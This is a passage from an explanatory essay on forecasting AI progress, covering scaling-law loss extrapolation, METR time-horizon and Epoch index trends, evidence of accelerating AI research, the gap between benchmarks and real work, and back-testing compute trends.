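OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the longest published extrapolation of loss for a frontier model. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's results, and measured loss on internal code outside the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate, but showed the result only on a chart, without a numerical error.

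This is stronger evidence than a fit to runs that have already finished, because OpenAI could not have adjusted the curve to match the outcome. But it is one case, and companies have less reason to publish failed predictions. The loss is also close enough to its floor that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. On the re-fitted Chinchilla curve, at Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a three- to fourfold error in compute.

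### Tuning matters more than any other choice

Lourie and colleagues ran the most thorough public test at small scale. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, and used models of 67 and 134 million for validation and 268 million for the final test. Each model was trained on 32 tokens per parameter. They also treated intermediate checkpoints as shorter runs, but dropped the two shortest because the formula fitted them poorly.

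The fit covers roughly 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the test reaches 1.4 × 10^19, about 70 times the compute (1.8 orders of magnitude). The largest test model has only about 8 times as many parameters as the largest fitted model, but compute grows faster than model size because tokens grow in proportion to parameters. With full tuning, the typical (root-mean-square) error grew only slightly over this distance, from 0.0033 bits per character at 67 million parameters to 0.0050 at 134 million and 0.0045 at 268 million.

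That accuracy depended on trying hundreds of hyperparameter settings for each small model. With 4 or 16 settings per size, noise hid the law. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256.

The team's theory of random search explains why so many settings are necessary. If seed-to-seed noise is small, the gap between the best of $M$ random settings and the best possible loss shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions that affect the loss near the optimum. Going from 4 settings to 256 cuts the gap by a factor of only 8 when $\gamma = 4$, but by about 4,000 when $\gamma = 1$. Lourie and colleagues found that $\gamma$ falls towards one as models grow, so the small models that determine the fit need the most tuning. However, they also take far less compute to train. One run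 with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

Other choices made an already visible scaling law more accurate. Selecting the best settings separately for each combination of model size and training length, rather than following the best run at each size, halved the mean squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate towards zero over the last fifth of training cut the mean squared error by 98%, making the typical error about seven times smaller. Forcing the exponents for parameters and data to be equal slightly reduced the error on the test models but increased it on the validation models.

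Porian and colleagues found that decay hardly affected the best split between model size and data. This is compatible with the benefit of decay, because if decay lowers the loss of every model, the predicted loss can change a lot while the best model size stays the same. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, with and without embeddings, and all of them gave a reasonable loss law. The counting method can therefore have little effect on loss predictions even when it greatly affects the choice of model size.

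The law could still be inaccurate further beyond the data. As the previous section described, fits to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but had very different loss floors. A test at 70 times the compute can't detect most of that disagreement, so passing it is only weak evidence that a forecast at 10,000 times the compute will be accurate.

The table puts these results beside the test of the Chinchilla formula described in the previous section.

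| Test | Largest run in the fit | Distance extrapolated in compute | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's trend, checked with GPT-3 | about 10^21 FLOP | about 2 orders of magnitude | small deviations on a chart |
| GPT-4 | at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | 4 orders | close on a chart |
| Lourie and colleagues | 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.8 orders | 0.0045 bits per character |
| *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* | as little as 1/1,024 of the test run's compute | up to 3 orders | 9% to 11% on one set of runs |

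Distance alone doesn't determine the error, since the longest extrapolation was apparently much more accurate than one a tenth as long. The cases are few and use different text and different measures of loss, so I would not fit a trend to these errors.

### Curves with breaks

A power law with a floor can bend only once, as it flattens out. Some measured curves bend more often, or even get worse for a while before improving again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

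$$y = E + K\,x^{-b}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \left[1+(x/d_i)^{1/w_i}\right]^{-w_i s_i}.$$

Here $y$ is the loss or error rate, $x$ is compute, data or model size, and $E$ is the floor. Each of the $n$ breaks multiplies the power law by a factor $B_i$, which has a position $d_i$, a change of slope $s_i$ and a width $w_i$. A small $w_i$ means a sharp break. When $x$ is well below $d_i$, the factor is close to 1. When $x$ is well above $d_i$, the factor behaves like $(x/d_i)^{-s_i}$, which adds $s_i$ to the exponent. With no breaks, the formula is the usual power law with a floor.

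A forecaster can choose the number of breaks by holding out the largest available runs, fitting each version of the formula to the rest, and seeing which version best predicts the held-out runs. A formula with enough breaks can match any smooth curve, so a close fit alone doesn't show that it will predict larger runs.

On a benchmark from earlier research, the broken form extrapolated best on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The best of four simpler forms did so on 14% and 10%. The size of the gains varied a lot, which these shares don't show. The table gives typical errors on held-out points, as approximate percentages, for fits against the amount of training data.

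| Quantity predicted | Straight power law | Power law with a floor | With breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, language model with 1.07 billion parameters | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Loss, language model with 17 million parameters | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Loss, translation model with 6 + 6 layers | 26% | 3.8% | 0.14% |
| Error rate, ImageNet with 10 examples per class (BiT/101/3) | 13% | 13% | 0.7% |
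| Error rate, Caltech101 with 25 examples per class (MiX/B/16) | 8% | 8% | 19% |

For ordinary language-model loss, adding a floor reduces the error much more than adding breaks. Across the five language models in the benchmark, adding a floor cut the error by a factor of 10 to 22. Then adding breaks cut it by at most another factor of 1.7, and increased it for the smallest model. Breaks help much more with some translation losses and with error rates on specific tasks, but they can also increase the error, as in the last row.

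Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the idea to several inputs that change together, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. The unified form also allows for overfitting, where repeated training on the same data eventually makes predictions worse. It had the lowest extrapolation error on 61% of 23 image tasks and 89% of 9 language tasks. Neither the Chinchilla formula nor a version of it that accounts for repeated data had the lowest error on any task. The other formulas tested were simplified versions of the unified form, so the percentages don't compare it with a wide range of independent alternatives.

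On runs from the Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann's team supplied, the typical error on held-out losses was 1.7% with the Chinchilla formula and 0.4% with the unified form. On another set of language models, trained at a constant learning rate, the errors were 7.2% and 0.8%. The larger errors fit the finding that losses are harder to extrapolate without learning-rate decay, although the two sets of models also differ in other ways.

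The unified form is more accurate, but it has many more constants to estimate, and the fitting procedure takes 20,000 steps from each of 20 random starting points. A forecaster with ten runs would be better off fitting a simple curve and giving a range that reflects the uncertainty.

### Why no formula can place a break beyond the data

Suppose the exponent will increase by 0.1 at some position $d$, and the forecaster has only runs below it. If the break is very gradual ($w = 1$), the excess loss at a tenth of $d$ is about 1% lower than it would be without the break, which a slightly different slope could explain just as well. If the break is sharp ($w = 0.1$), the difference at a tenth of $d$ is about one part in a trillion, and even at half of $d$ it is only 0.001%. But at 100 times $d$, the same break lowers the excess loss by 37%.

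Curves that break sharply at different points beyond the data are practically identical over the data. Least squares gives them the same score, as would any other method that scores curves by their fit. More runs at the same scales would reduce noise but couldn't distinguish between these curves.

Caballero and colleagues showed this limit with small models that learned to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. The broken form predicted the rest of the curve only if the fitted runs included training sets of at least 720 examples. When the team simulated the curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, they still needed data up to about 415 examples. The 2026 paper found that with several inputs, too, the fitted runs must come close to a break before the formula can extrapolate past it.

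A forecaster can still give a probability of a break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes most methods for producing a single best curve even though extrapolations are inherently uncertain, and argues for a Bayesian approach that reports the uncertainty. Such an approach can widen the forecast based on how other curves have behaved. The width then depends on how similar those curves are to the new one, and the new data can't establish that similarity.

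### Controlled runs and pooled models

All the successful predictions above used controlled runs, in which one team trained a series of models on the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), architecture and methods. Prediction is harder for an outsider who collects published models from different companies.

The models may not have the same loss floor. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and tokenizer, and the floor also depends on the text. At 10^24 FLOP, the re-fitted Chinchilla curve is only about 0.14 above its floor. If two companies' floors differ by 0.05, or 2.5% of the total loss, the model with the higher floor appears to have used about a fifth of the compute it did. Testing all the models on the same text and measuring loss per character instead of per token removes part of this problem,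 but not the effect of different training data.

Newer models also tend to combine more compute with better methods, and a fit that pools models from different years attributes the whole improvement to compute. Suppose the true exponent for excess loss is 0.178, compute grows 5x per year, and better methods lower loss as much as another 3x in compute would each year. A line through each year's best model then has an exponent of 0.30. For a run with 100 times more compute and today's methods, it predicts that excess loss will fall to 25% of its current value, but the correct figure is 44%. The pooled exponent would give the correct forecast if methods kept improving at the same pace while compute grew 100-fold.

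Outsiders also have to estimate compute, and random errors in those estimates flatten the slope. This partly offsets the effect of better methods, but forecasters usually can't tell by how much. They also can't easily find out which models were poorly tuned or had unusual learning-rate schedules. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

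A developer, by contrast, can choose the scale of each run. Lourie and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed budget among runs to minimise the error at the target scale. The best division depends on how much of the budget a run uses at each scale, how hard it is to tune, and its forecast weight. Runs in the middle of the range need less tuning because errors there hardly change the forecast. The developer can also train one intermediate model before committing to the largest run, which is the most direct way to look for a break in the trend. Caballero and colleagues say that organisations with more compute can collect more data points, and so may be able to foresee more than universities can.

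There seems to be no direct test in which a developer and an outsider forecast the same run, so the size of this advantage is unknown. It comes from controlling the training runs, which doesn't require being inside a company. Lourie and colleagues' smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU, and anyone can fit a curve to an open series of runs. But outsiders can't reproduce a company's private data and methods, so their curves may not apply to its next model.

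Controlling every training run doesn't protect a fit from a mistake that all the runs share. Kaplan's team trained its own models on one dataset with consistent methods, but the fixed warmup and the way it counted parameters still biased its estimate of how to split compute between model size and data. A developer who changes the data mix or training method for the final run also loses much of the advantage of control, because the small runs then follow a different loss curve from the final run.

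## Extending a trend in measured capability

An accurate forecast of training compute or loss does not show which tasks a model will be able to do, so many forecasters extend a trend in measured capability directly, usually against release dates. This avoids carrying errors from one fit into the next, but it depends on tests that keep changing, because evaluators have to write harder ones whenever models master the old ones.

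### Why a loss forecast is not a capability forecast

Loss averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. Even if a model's reliability on single steps improves smoothly, its success on whole tasks may not. Suppose a task requires 100 independent steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A forecaster who had seen only models below 95% would be extending a nearly flat line of success rates close to zero.

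In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho collected existing data on how task scores change with scale and found that only 39% of the tasks scaled predictably. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so a task that scales predictably in one team's runs may not in another's.

Loss tracks capability only while the pretraining data stay the same. If a company replaces some web text with code, its model may have a higher loss on web text but program better. Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because it rewards a model for completing tasks rather than for predicting text. A loss curve from one controlled series of runs is therefore of little use for predicting how capability will change across companies and years.

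### How METR gets a trend from passes and failures

METR's time horizon, the best-known direct measure of capability, comes from the two fits outlined earlier. In the first, METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task that takes people a time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Maximum likelihood picks both values separately for each AI model. The tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts as much as about 4.5 unrelated tasks. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

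$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The 80% horizon is therefore $h/4^{1/\beta}$. A 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3 hours if $\beta$ is 1, but only 1.2 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6.

The second fit, the OLS line of log $h$ against release date, normally uses only models that set a record at release.

A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

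The logistic curve can also fit badly. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

AI models occasionally fail very short, trivial tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To test this, METR took its results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

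### How much the modelling choices matter

METR's note on these choices, from March 2026, followed the discovery of a mistake. The fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note then tried other reasonable choices, with these effects on recent models:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Different curve for success against task length | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
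| Private tasks only | usually within 5% to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | lower for most |
| Correction for noise in human times | about 30% lower (0% to 60%) | about 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | little change |

Most of the changes lower the 50% horizon, so the published figures for the strongest models are probably somewhat too high. This is partly because the human times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. At least one correction raises the horizon instead. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts increases horizons by 28% to 47%.

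METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these decisions. Task choice often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and the published confidence intervals already include this effect. Even a few tasks can matter. For example, Opus 4.6's 40% drop on private tasks came almost entirely from its unusually good performance on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

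Errors of this size have little effect on forecast dates if the slope is right. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a horizon that is 35% too high makes the forecast date for any threshold less than three months too early. But the errors are largest for the newest and most capable models, which have the largest forecast weights, so they can also affect the slope.

The suite also lacks very long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes over 30 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to almost 16 months of progress at the same doubling time. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A forecaster who extends the line to tasks of a month or a year is therefore going beyond what the suite can measure,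 as well as beyond the data.

### How the doubling time fell from seven months to under four

METR's published doubling times have fallen by about half since 2025. The last column of the table shows how much the horizon would grow in three years at each rate.

| Fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3x | 35x |
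| January 2026: models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 48x |
| January 2026: models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6x | 100x |
| January 2026: models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9x | 330x |
| November 2026: longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months | 10x | 1,000x |

The fitted rate rose from 1.7 doublings per year in March 2025 to 2.8 in January 2026. Models released in the meantime added only about 0.15 doublings per year, while starting the fit in 2023 instead of 2019 added 0.35 and the new tasks added 0.57. This split depends on the order of the steps, because the new tasks left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged and made a difference only in the fit starting in 2023. A forecaster who switched to the new tasks first would attribute none of the increase to them and 0.92 doublings per year to the later start date.

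The last row comes from the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added ten months of new models and changed the tasks again, so comparing its figure with January's doesn't show how much AI progress itself sped up.

The faster pace was arguably visible from the start. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, METR's original report mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, against 210 historically. The November figure is within METR's early range, so the estimate from the short window turned out to be more accurate,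 though nobody could have been confident of that in early 2025, for the reasons given in the section on changes in growth.

Part of the measured speed of improvement may also come from using human time as the unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up as it crossed the flat region and slow down afterwards. Slopes that depend on models in that region are therefore suspect, but the flat region can't account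 for growth from 5 hours to 12.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

Choosing a doubling time assumes that the trend is exponential. A forum reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, dropped this assumption. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and treated AI models as the students and tasks as the questions. A task's difficulty depended on the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, plus a random amount, because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard.

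The reanalysis then fitted four curves to ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic and power-law curves bent upwards, and the saturating curve flattened out at a ceiling. All four had about equal predictive accuracy by a standard measure. For each curve, the table gives the mean date and 95% interval for reaching a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length.

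| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it as a possible marker for fully automated coding. At 2,000 working hours a year, it is over 8,000 times the length of the longest task in METR's January suite. The linear and quadratic dates differ by 10 months at the one-month threshold and by 31 months at the 125-year threshold. The saturating curve differs from both by much more, and the usual comparison of crossing dates omits it. The intervals are also too narrow because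 the reanalysis treats the human times as exact, a limitation it acknowledges.

METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that only a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would probably fit the whole period well. A refit with the older models was inconclusive. The four scores were even closer together, though all the smooth curves fit poorly around a bend in the data in about 2024. The reanalysis's preferred fit leaves out the older models because they belong to a slower period. That seems reasonable, but it also removes the data that could best rule out strong curvature. METR still uses an exponential because it fit models released up to March 2025 better than either a linear or a hyperbolic curve. That comparison included none of the later models whose results suggest faster growth.

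The reanalysis also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported 15 minutes. The reanalysis got 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because the hardest tasks reduce average success more than the easiest ones raise it. METR staff answered that their logistic curve already covers random tasks, since it is fitted to every attempt at each length, and the reanalysis withdrew its claim that METR measures the typical case. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated noise in guessed task lengths as real variation in difficulty. Switching definitions moves the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by 10 to 20 months, so the dispute matters more for judging what current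 models can do than for the forecast.

Because the data don't determine the shape of the trend, forecasters turn to mechanisms. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one reason to expect an upward bend. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a project of several months is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. If agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably, they might be able to manage projects of almost any length by splitting them up. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. METR's definition also excludes work that people could trivially split into independent pieces, so truly year-long tasks may be too rare to test.

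*METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending is a sizable share of the total. The November doubling time shows no slowdown so far.

### Epoch's index and its tests for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of METR's problems by using many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. Each AI model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a slope $a_j$. The expected score is

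$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they were never run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. When one benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can still measure progress, which a single set of tasks doesn't allow. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, so a forecast of 170 points can't be checked against a job the way a forecast of 40 hours can in principle.

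Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: this index, METR's log horizons, one measure built from a set of mathematics benchmarks, and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Each curve was judged by how well it predicted the results of models released in the six months after the data used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

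WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, don't suit the way companies have trained recent models. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

The three measures are not fully independent because they all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Several upward-bending curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could conclude that progress had sped up but not how fast it was. The choice of model matters for forecasts because two lines imply that the acceleration is over, while a hyperbolic curve implies that it will continue without limit.

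### Two forecasts that were too slow

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted what METR's highest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The leading model at the time of her forecast had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

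Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median forecast, but ten months remained in the forecast period, and the model had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

Cotra's method was sound by most standards, since she started from the long trend and adjusted part of the way towards the recent one. Using the 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later would have given about 32 hours, within her range. Getting from 5 hours to 100 by the end of the year requires a doubling every 81 days, which is faster than any of METR's published trends. Cotra also doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the outcome, so the size of her error may stay uncertain even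 if its direction is clear.

The second case concerns the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had built a forecasting model in which AI gradually speeds up its own development. That model gave a less than 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR inferred at Anthropic in November 2026.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on that assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. The main measurement was a change of slope in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

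| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main fit | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

The second row matters more than the first because reasonable changes to the analysis bring the central estimate down to 1.1x, which is hardly an acceleration and falls below the main interval's lower end of 1.5x. METR suggested that the figure across all developers may be lower because the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

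A one-off jump could also explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that this fit the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope. dprkay also noticed that some points appeared to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, they aren't independent, and the 95% interval is too narrow.

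METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because of the redactions mentioned earlier. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on hidden evidence. In a related review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

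The assessment measures the past year, and forecasts based on it vary widely. dprkay's post gives the new slope as 29 index points a year, so the old one was about 15. Two more years would add about 30 points at the old rate and 58 at the new one. If the rate doubled again every year, those two years would add 174 points.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why the last case deserves attention. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so doubling the overall pace of progress through methods alone requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

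The squaring assumes equal importance, with labour counting for 50%. If labour counted for 70%, a 2.5-fold improvement in methods would need a speed-up of 3.7 times instead of 6.3. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself with little human help less than a year away, and Mowshowitz (2026) reads it the same way in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The extrapolation is naive because one measured change of slope, with a range from 1.1x to 2.9x, can't show whether the slope will change again.

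### The objection that capability has no scale

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, we need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Nobody has such a scale for capability. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but a small increase in score can correspond to a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

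Fithian's result is an example of this problem, since equal steps in log horizon aren't equally difficult. The problem most weakens claims about acceleration. If an index rises by 15 points one year and 29 the next, but each of the later points represents about half as much improvement, then the rate of progress was about the same in both years. METR's 1.9x is a ratio of two such slopes, so it holds only if the index measures improvement evenly across that range.

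The choice of scale matters less for forecasts of when a model will pass a particular test, such as completing half of all 40-hour tasks in a suite, because whether the model passes doesn't depend on the scale. The forecaster still needs a scale on which the past trend is straight, but can choose one by how well it has predicted, without claiming that its units are units of intelligence. Log horizon has predicted reasonably well, although changes in its doubling time show that its trend isn't perfectly straight. Epoch AI found acceleration on three differently constructed scales, which a distortion in only one of them couldn't explain. This only partly answers the concern that the acceleration comes from the choice of scale, since all three could be stretched in the same direction.

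### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam accepts that the benchmark trends are real but argues that they are a misleading guide to useful work. He cites the gaps of 33 and 41 times described in the first section. He also estimated the 80% horizon of the best model on September 1, 2026, by converting Epoch's index to METR's scale. The result was 26.7 hours, by his calculation 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

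METR says its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. It also says its human completion times come from skilled contractors who don't know the codebase, so an experienced employee would be faster. METR also found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

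The November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two leading models roughly tied on Epoch's index but differed by 17 percentage points on these tasks, so even a perfect forecast of the index would have missed a large difference in usefulness.

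Naam's critics have replied that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some real tasks are impossible for any model. Impossible tasks can explain a large gap in horizons. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible at every length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With $\beta = 0.6$, this makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter, although the model's ability hasn't changed. The 50% horizon falls by less than half. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate, and the 80% horizon would be zero. Comparisons at 80% therefore exaggerate the gap in ability, though the full measured gap still matters to an employer who needs 80% reliability.

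If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast dates for real work by only about 18 months. Naam's more important claim for forecasting is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the benchmark trend would have the wrong slope for real work, and a fixed correction could not repair it. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this, and the work that OpenAI's staff give to AI may have become harder over the same months.

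## Testing a trend on past data and stating the forecast

A forecaster can test an extrapolation by redoing it with only the data available at an earlier date and comparing the result with what followed. Published compute trends are now old enough for a few such tests. One trend overshot GPT-4's training compute more than 5,000-fold, while another came within a factor of two of the largest training run known today.

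### The rolling back-test

A single test from a single date could succeed or fail by luck, so forecasters repeat it from many dates:

1. Choose a cut-off date and discard everything published after it, including later corrections to compute estimates.
2. Fit the line again, and repeat every decision about outliers, breaks and starting years.
3. Forecast one, two and five years ahead, and record each error in orders of magnitude.
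4. Move the cut-off forward by a year and start again.
5. Plot the typical error at each horizon against the horizon, and count how many outcomes fell inside the prediction interval.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. For example, a back-test from early 2018 that leaves out the AlphaGo models uses knowledge that nobody had at the time.

A plot of forecast error against horizon helps to show what went wrong. The error grows slowly with the horizon if the scatter is independent, faster if shocks persist, and in direct proportion to the horizon if the slope is wrong.

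Overlapping tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. With yearly data from 2010 to 2026 and at least six years in each fit, a forecaster can make seven five-year forecasts, from cut-offs in 2015 to 2021. Neighbouring forecasts share four of their five future years, so if shocks persist, their errors have a correlation of about 0.8. The average of all seven errors is then about as informative as the average of two independent errors. One unexpected surge could easily make all seven forecasts too low. Farmer and Lafond could spread their tests over 53 technologies, but AI training compute has only one history to test.

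A back-test also needs simple baselines to compare the forecast against. A forecast that is off by a factor of three is poor if assuming no change would have been off by a factor of two, but good if that assumption would have been off by a factor of 100. Two useful baselines for compute are that it stays at the latest record and that it doubles every two years, the pace OpenAI found for 1959 to 2012.

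### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute ended with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown by $2^{65/3.4}$, or about 570,000-fold, in the 65 months to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 was about 100-fold.

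The table compares this extrapolation with the two rivals, all starting from AlphaGo Zero.

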